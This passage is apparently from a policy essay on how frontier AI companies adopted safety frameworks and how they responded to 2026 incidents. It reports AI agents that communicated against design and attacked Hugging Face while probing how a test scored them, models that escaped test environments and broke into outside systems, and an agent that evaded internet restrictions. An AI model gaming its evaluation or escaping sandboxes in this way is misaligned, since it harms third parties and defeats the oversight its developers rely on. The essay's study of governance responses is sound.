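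OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which now has High and Critical risk levels. Google DeepMind published a policy based on Critical Capability Levels in May 2024. According to Mengesha, these policies specify who makes decisions, require written reports on a model's capabilities, and firmly commit the companies to halt work or withhold a model if it lacks the required safeguards.

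Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a policy.

| Step | Date | Months after Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind's policy and the Seoul promises | May 2024 | 8 |
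| Twelve companies have policies | March 2025 | 18 |
| European Union's code of practice | July 2025 | 22 |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | September 2025 | 24 |
| SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 28 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | July 2026 | 34 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 40 |

This was very fast compared with most of the historical cases. It needed no disaster, and it went from one company's idea to a state law in two years. But the companies did not act entirely on their own, because the governments that organised the Seoul summit gave them a deadline. Publishing a policy also takes little effort. The eighteen months cover only the last part of a learning cycle, because Anthropic had already worked out the rule by the start of that period.

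Meanwhile, the time horizon grew about 17-fold between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's table when the twelfth policy came out.

Companies also adopted safety policies much more readily than they copied the best parts of each other's. In *Evaluating AI companies' frontier safety frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve could have scored 52%. These practices were public and free to copy, but no company had adopted them all. In the five-step loop, companies were trying rules and the results were visible, but companies either did not recognise which rules were better or did not want to adopt them.

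### From company policy to law

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what safeguards they need, so the companies still set most of the rules themselves. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months after California's law was signed and had it revised to follow California's approach, which suggests that states can copy each other quickly.

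The European code is more detailed. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, but they don't have to sign it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These laws give developers a reason both to keep their published promises and to promise less. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a document to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one version to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". A company may have innocent reasons for separating its legal duties from more ambitious plans, but if regulators can enforce only the legal version, the stronger promises remain voluntary.

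### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had made the original policy distinctive and was its most demanding part. Anthropic had been the first company to adopt such a policy, 29 months earlier.

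There had been signs that this could happen. Mengesha notes that an earlier Anthropic provision allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar provision to its policy in April 2025. These provisions are understandable, since a pause by one careful company does little good if a careless one continues and takes its customers. The same problem arises in Han and colleagues' model of a short race.

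Conditional promises can sustain a norm or help end it, depending on how many other developers must comply. Suppose five developers each keep a safeguard only as long as at least two of the others do. The norm survives if two developers abandon it, because each of the remaining three still has two others complying. If a third leaves, the last two give up as well. If every developer insists that all four others comply, a single breach ends the norm. Provisions like Anthropic's and OpenAI's are closer to this second case, because either company could cite one reckless rival as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

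Mengesha writes that companies may also resist firm triggers because vague ones leave them more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A trigger in the wrong place can also discredit the whole policy. If a company stops work over a model that turns out to be harmless, its managers and investors will press it to relax the rule.

A company that drops its pledge to pause can still pause, and some developers did pause work later in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. But rivals can rely much less on a company that decides during each crisis whether to stop than on one that has promised in advance.

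### Did companies do what they promised?

The policies changed some decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and filters because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added safeguards. Both companies could still release their products, so neither case tested whether they would stop if their policies required it.

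In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what each had made public about eight earlier commitments, which companies first made in July 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

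A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it didn't say whether it kept it. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail, so their security may be better than the 17% suggests. But silence causes much the same problem for a decentralized norm as a breach, because other companies can't copy a safeguard or object to its absence if they don't know whether it exists.

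Deadlines were easier to check. In February 2025 xAI published a draft policy and said it would release a revised version within three months. It released the revision in August, about three months late, and no authority could penalise it for the delay.

A published threshold can still leave room for argument about whether a company has crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. She based this on METR's unusual access to the company. Mother Jones points out that evaluators get such access only if a company agrees.

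Governments are not well placed to fill the gap. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In most of these countries, then, a developer that found a dangerous failure would have no well-established official channel for warning others.

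### Does competition spread good practice or erode it?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes companies can compete to be responsible, which he calls a race to the top. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the media.

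This mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and it is consistent with OpenAI publishing its own policy within three months of Anthropic's. But Amodei has an interest in the theory and offers no figures. Other companies may have acted because they expected regulation, and the largest group of them published only after governments had set a date. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

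He also objects that Anthropic's example matters only if the company stays near the front of the race, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Other companies may then copy its pace along with its precautions. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

If recruits and customers drive the spread of good practice, the practices they can see should spread first. The record fits this fairly well. A safety policy on a company's website is visible and costs little, and twelve companies had one within eighteen months. Security for model weights is expensive and mostly invisible, and companies disclosed very little about it. A pledge to pause is visible, but keeping it could make a company lose its place in the market, and even its inventor gave it up. Competition seems to encourage cheap, visible precautions and discourage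 expensive ones, which probably include some of the most important for preventing a catastrophe.

Openness about AI research is a recent test of decentralized norms. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures on how well AI performed the company's research tasks, and Google soon released a similar chart. Naam wants companies to compete to be more transparent, and complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. When METR investigated Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish defended redacting evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their own AI research.

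## What changed after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 AI developers had the kind of failure that trial and error depends on. It was serious enough to alarm people but hurt nobody, and everyone involved could still change their rules afterwards. The next five months are therefore the nearest thing to a direct test of decentralized learning about frontier AI. Because they are only one case and much else happened at the same time, they are better evidence of how long each step took than of what caused it.

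### The attack and the other break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

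On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April. By November, AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems dozens of times, according to Random Lengths News.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because it did minimal economic damage. But he argued that more capable agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. His request was a promising start, because nuclear operators often responded to foreign accidents by explaining why their own reactors were different. It also fits the experiments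 in which people took more precautions after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

### What followed, and when

The table counts days from 11 July and sorts the responses into four kinds. "Words" are statements and proposals that don't yet bind anyone. A unilateral act is one company acting alone. A shared rule is one that several companies or states have accepted, even if nobody can enforce it. A verifiable rule is one that outsiders can check.

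| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 20 at most | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Words |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Unilateral act |
| 30 July | 19 | Anthropic discloses its own models' break-ins | Unilateral act |
| 18 August | 38 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Unilateral act |
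| 26 August | 46 | METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, report on the attack | Outside check of one event, but no rule |
| 12 September | 63 | Amodei calls for slower development, and three rivals agree | Words |
| 12 September | 63 | Anthropic pledges to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Words at first, then the start of a verifiable rule at Anthropic |
| 24 September | 75 | The press reports plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Words |
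| By 25 September | 76 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Unilateral act |
| 29 September | 80 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Shared rule |
| November | 114 to 142 | Six countries and ten companies back the Paris call | Shared rule |
| 18 November | 130 | California publishes recommendations for stricter laws | Words |
| 30 November | 142 | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | Unilateral act |
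| 30 November | 142 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting rule | Unilateral act |
| 30 November | 142 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Words |
| 3 December | 145 | Companies accept deadlines under the accord | Shared rule, partly verifiable |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is dated only by month, so it may have come before the attack. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. One version lists 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *should we pace ai self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, puts the total above 1,300. The signatories did not promise to slow down, and pointed out that every company is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish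 "common knowledge", meaning that people know that others also see a possible need to coordinate. People need this kind of shared expectation before they will make sacrifices for a norm.

The companies' leaders agreed within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven in the evening. But they were only sharing an opinion, which they could do without delaying a product. Their first joint deadline for action, the hiring of auditors, fell 110 days later.

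### The accord and the evaluators

That deadline comes from the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Journalists immediately asked how anyone would enforce the plan (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). A government task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set dates.

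According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for making sure models don't enter other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor can examine the right things. The companies write their own internal standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with different rules.

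Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could check more. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says they could publish findings independently, with limited restrictions for security and confidentiality. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

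*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. This is probably the most important practical change since July, because pledges to slow down mean little to rivals who can't check them. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the arrangement would remain "company-controlled" until companies settled and published the measures they were committing to.

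### How long each part of the cycle took

People noticed the attack quickly. Hugging Face made it public after five days, and after nine days, OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research did not publish independent accounts until day 46.

Settling on a better rule has taken much longer. On day 142, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published different answers a few hours apart. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) says that Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worry about how much smarter than people it should become. Widespread adoption can't begin until companies know which rule they are adopting, so L, the length of the learning cycle, already exceeded 145 days when the accord's signatories met in December, and it was still growing.

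If the length of tasks that agents can do doubles every four months, it grows about 2.3-fold in 145 days and about 3.2-fold by the accord's last deadline, on day 204. Controls designed for the agents of July 2026 would then have to work on agents that can do tasks about three times as long.

The companies were not slow by the standards of other industries. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies plan to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. That would be about six months after the attack, whereas American utilities took nine months to set up INPO. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

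Its founders have not yet said what it could do to a member that breaks the rules. They modelled it on FINRA, the body American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too. They went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

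### Lessons that didn't hold or came late

OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another failure. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, the company held back some of its training and moved staff and computing power to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It also slowed the release of new models (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). OpenAI started its largest planned training run on 28 August.

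Twenty-three days later, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused all training and testing of its most capable models. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links this second pause to a series of security incidents, including the chatbot case.

In September, as in the July attack, an agent reached an outside system that it was supposed to be cut off from, even though OpenAI had known about this danger for two months and had stopped work to deal with it. The September incident was far less serious, and OpenAI reacted within days, which may be a sign that monitoring had improved. But fixing the weakness that agents used last time may do little against agents that look for another. Yudkowsky's critics and supporters were arguing about this problem when they discussed whether lessons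 carry over.

Some warnings also came too late to be useful. AI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government received no report until September. If someone had recognised and reported the case at once, other developers could have checked their own agents before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April and became public more than three months later. AI companies still had no common place to report incidents, whereas pilots can report a near miss to NASA within days.

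### A waiting period for self-improving AI

Most of these responses try to shorten the learning cycle. Amodei also wants to lengthen D, the time it takes the danger to change. He especially worries that recursive self-improvement could make AI advance faster than people can study it.

Amodei proposes a law that would stop a developer from using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models for 60 to 90 days after training it. Researchers could study the new model during that time while older models continued to help with the work. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. Buterin's soft pause would cut the computing power available to everyone, whereas this rule would restrict only one way of using it.

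A simple calculation shows how much time such a rule might gain. Let w be the waiting period, s₁ the speed of research with the older model's help, and s₂ the speed with the new one's. During the wait, researchers do s₁ × w of work when they could have done s₂ × w. Making up the difference at the faster speed delays the next model by

w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished.

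| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The speeds are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A waiting period slows development only a little when a new model is slightly better at research than the old one, and more as the gap grows. This is attractive because the rule has the most effect when self-improvement is most dangerous, and nobody has to predict when that will be. If a new model could build its successor almost at once, a 14-day rule would still allow about 26 generations a year, while a rule of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six.

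Fourteen days is also short compared with how long people have taken to understand AI systems. OpenAI could have traced the July attack to its own agents in that time, but the independent reports took 46 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would suit independent reporting much better. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is brief, and claims only that it prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one.

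Anthropic's rule lets the company decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. An engineer who uses a new model to fix slow software may also speed up development of the next model without intending to. A law would need tighter definitions and inspectors who could see what the models were doing.

### Why Amodei wants a law

The waiting period is one part of a larger proposal for American legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and a regulator could block a release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would also have to meet safety requirements before going beyond certain levels of capability.

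According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards voluntarily while governments worked on laws, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. He had made the same complaint about speed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. By the end of November, he was saying that only a law can ensure that most companies comply, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can go beyond.

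Anthropic's delay helps explain this. The company moved the first main stage of training its next model from November to January, and said no safety incident prompted the delay. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a delay of that length uses up nearly half the lead. A company can do that once or twice, but it can't keep doing so unless its rivals do the same.

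California has gone furthest towards binding rules. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations, which have yet to become law. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom has also told state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, much like the private regulators Ball proposed, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors.

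### Pauses that nobody outside can check

In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. It gave the example of its September pause, which it said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Mengesha described the same doubt about rivals' behaviour.

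Rivals had the same difficulty judging OpenAI's pauses. In early September, while Altman was discussing a joint pause with other companies, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause in training could free computers for paying customers, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up by pausing. Anthropic's delay is also incomplete, since Amodei says smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time.

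OpenAI has suggested a way to compare companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on 22 November for shared measures of progress, and for agreement on how much monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The measure OpenAI prefers is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

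(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and has published its own results over time.

InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Laws that set thresholds by training cost missed reasoning models in much the same way. OpenAI also calculated its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Publishing them was still useful, because rivals now have something specific to criticise or improve.

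### Who writes the rules, and who stays out

Some critics object less to slowing down than to who would be in charge of it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a few powerful companies in one country would end up agreeing on everyone's standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company may benefit from rules that hold everyone in place. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them.

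Anthropic's six-week delay, announced 79 days later, partly addresses his point but not Gomez's, because a company can be sincere about safety and still write standards that small rivals can't afford. Embedded evaluators, for example, might be a minor expense for Anthropic but a major one for a company with fifty employees.

Competition law is a related obstacle. Antitrust rules generally forbid competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like that. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Gomez replied that a small group of companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman thought companies could begin on safety without an exemption or a new law, and they have, but mostly through separate decisions. Companies can therefore copy each other's precautions, but the agreement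 they would most need, on a common pace, is legally risky.

The November agreement known as the Paris call shows how incomplete participation still is. BetaKit reports that Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories take an explicitly polycentric view, declaring that no single state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign it, nor did Google or Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

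Google and Meta signed the White House accord, so they accept some shared rules. But companies can choose between agreements with different members and duties, which makes it harder to say that any one agreement is the norm. Because Google never joined the Paris call, for example, critics cannot accuse it of breaking that agreement and can only criticize it for not joining.

Competition from China limits every American plan to slow down. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because he thinks less careful projects would otherwise overtake them. Berkowitz noticed no similar change of mind among Chinese developers in September. Amodei hopes for agreements in stages, beginning with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and later covering tests before release and the speed of self-improvement.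 He argues that a country would lose little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thinks the necessary cooperation is highly unrealistic at present. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan began with international coordination.

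Others think a slower pace would not be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts expect Amodei's proposal to fail against the most dangerous advances. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) calls even the best practice that Anthropic is trying to spread "woefully inadequate". If he is right, that practice would be inadequate even if every company adopted it.

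### Did it take a crisis?

Before July 2026, twelve companies had published AI safety policies and California had passed an AI law without a disaster to prompt them. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, had claimed that March that progress on governing AI would need a crisis. These examples show that the claim is too strong for rules that place little burden on companies.

The evidence for the claim is stronger for rules that are expensive to follow. Five months before the attack, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. In the five months after the attack, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work, Anthropic delayed a major model, and six rivals accepted deadlines for outside audits. Companies had taken few comparable steps in the previous three years.

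The attack may not be the only cause of these changes. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack was his second. Anthropic denies that any incident caused its six-week delay. When the four leaders agreed, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and American elections were less than two months away. These other factors might have led to some of the same measures without an attack, though probably later.

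The crisis also wasn't enough to produce a binding national rule in the United States by early December. Companies acted soonest where someone had already done the preparation. METR already had staff who knew how to test frontier models, so Anthropic could agree to an outside assessment within weeks of Amodei's essay. But nobody had developed a reliable way to compare the capabilities of rival companies' models, which OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence require.
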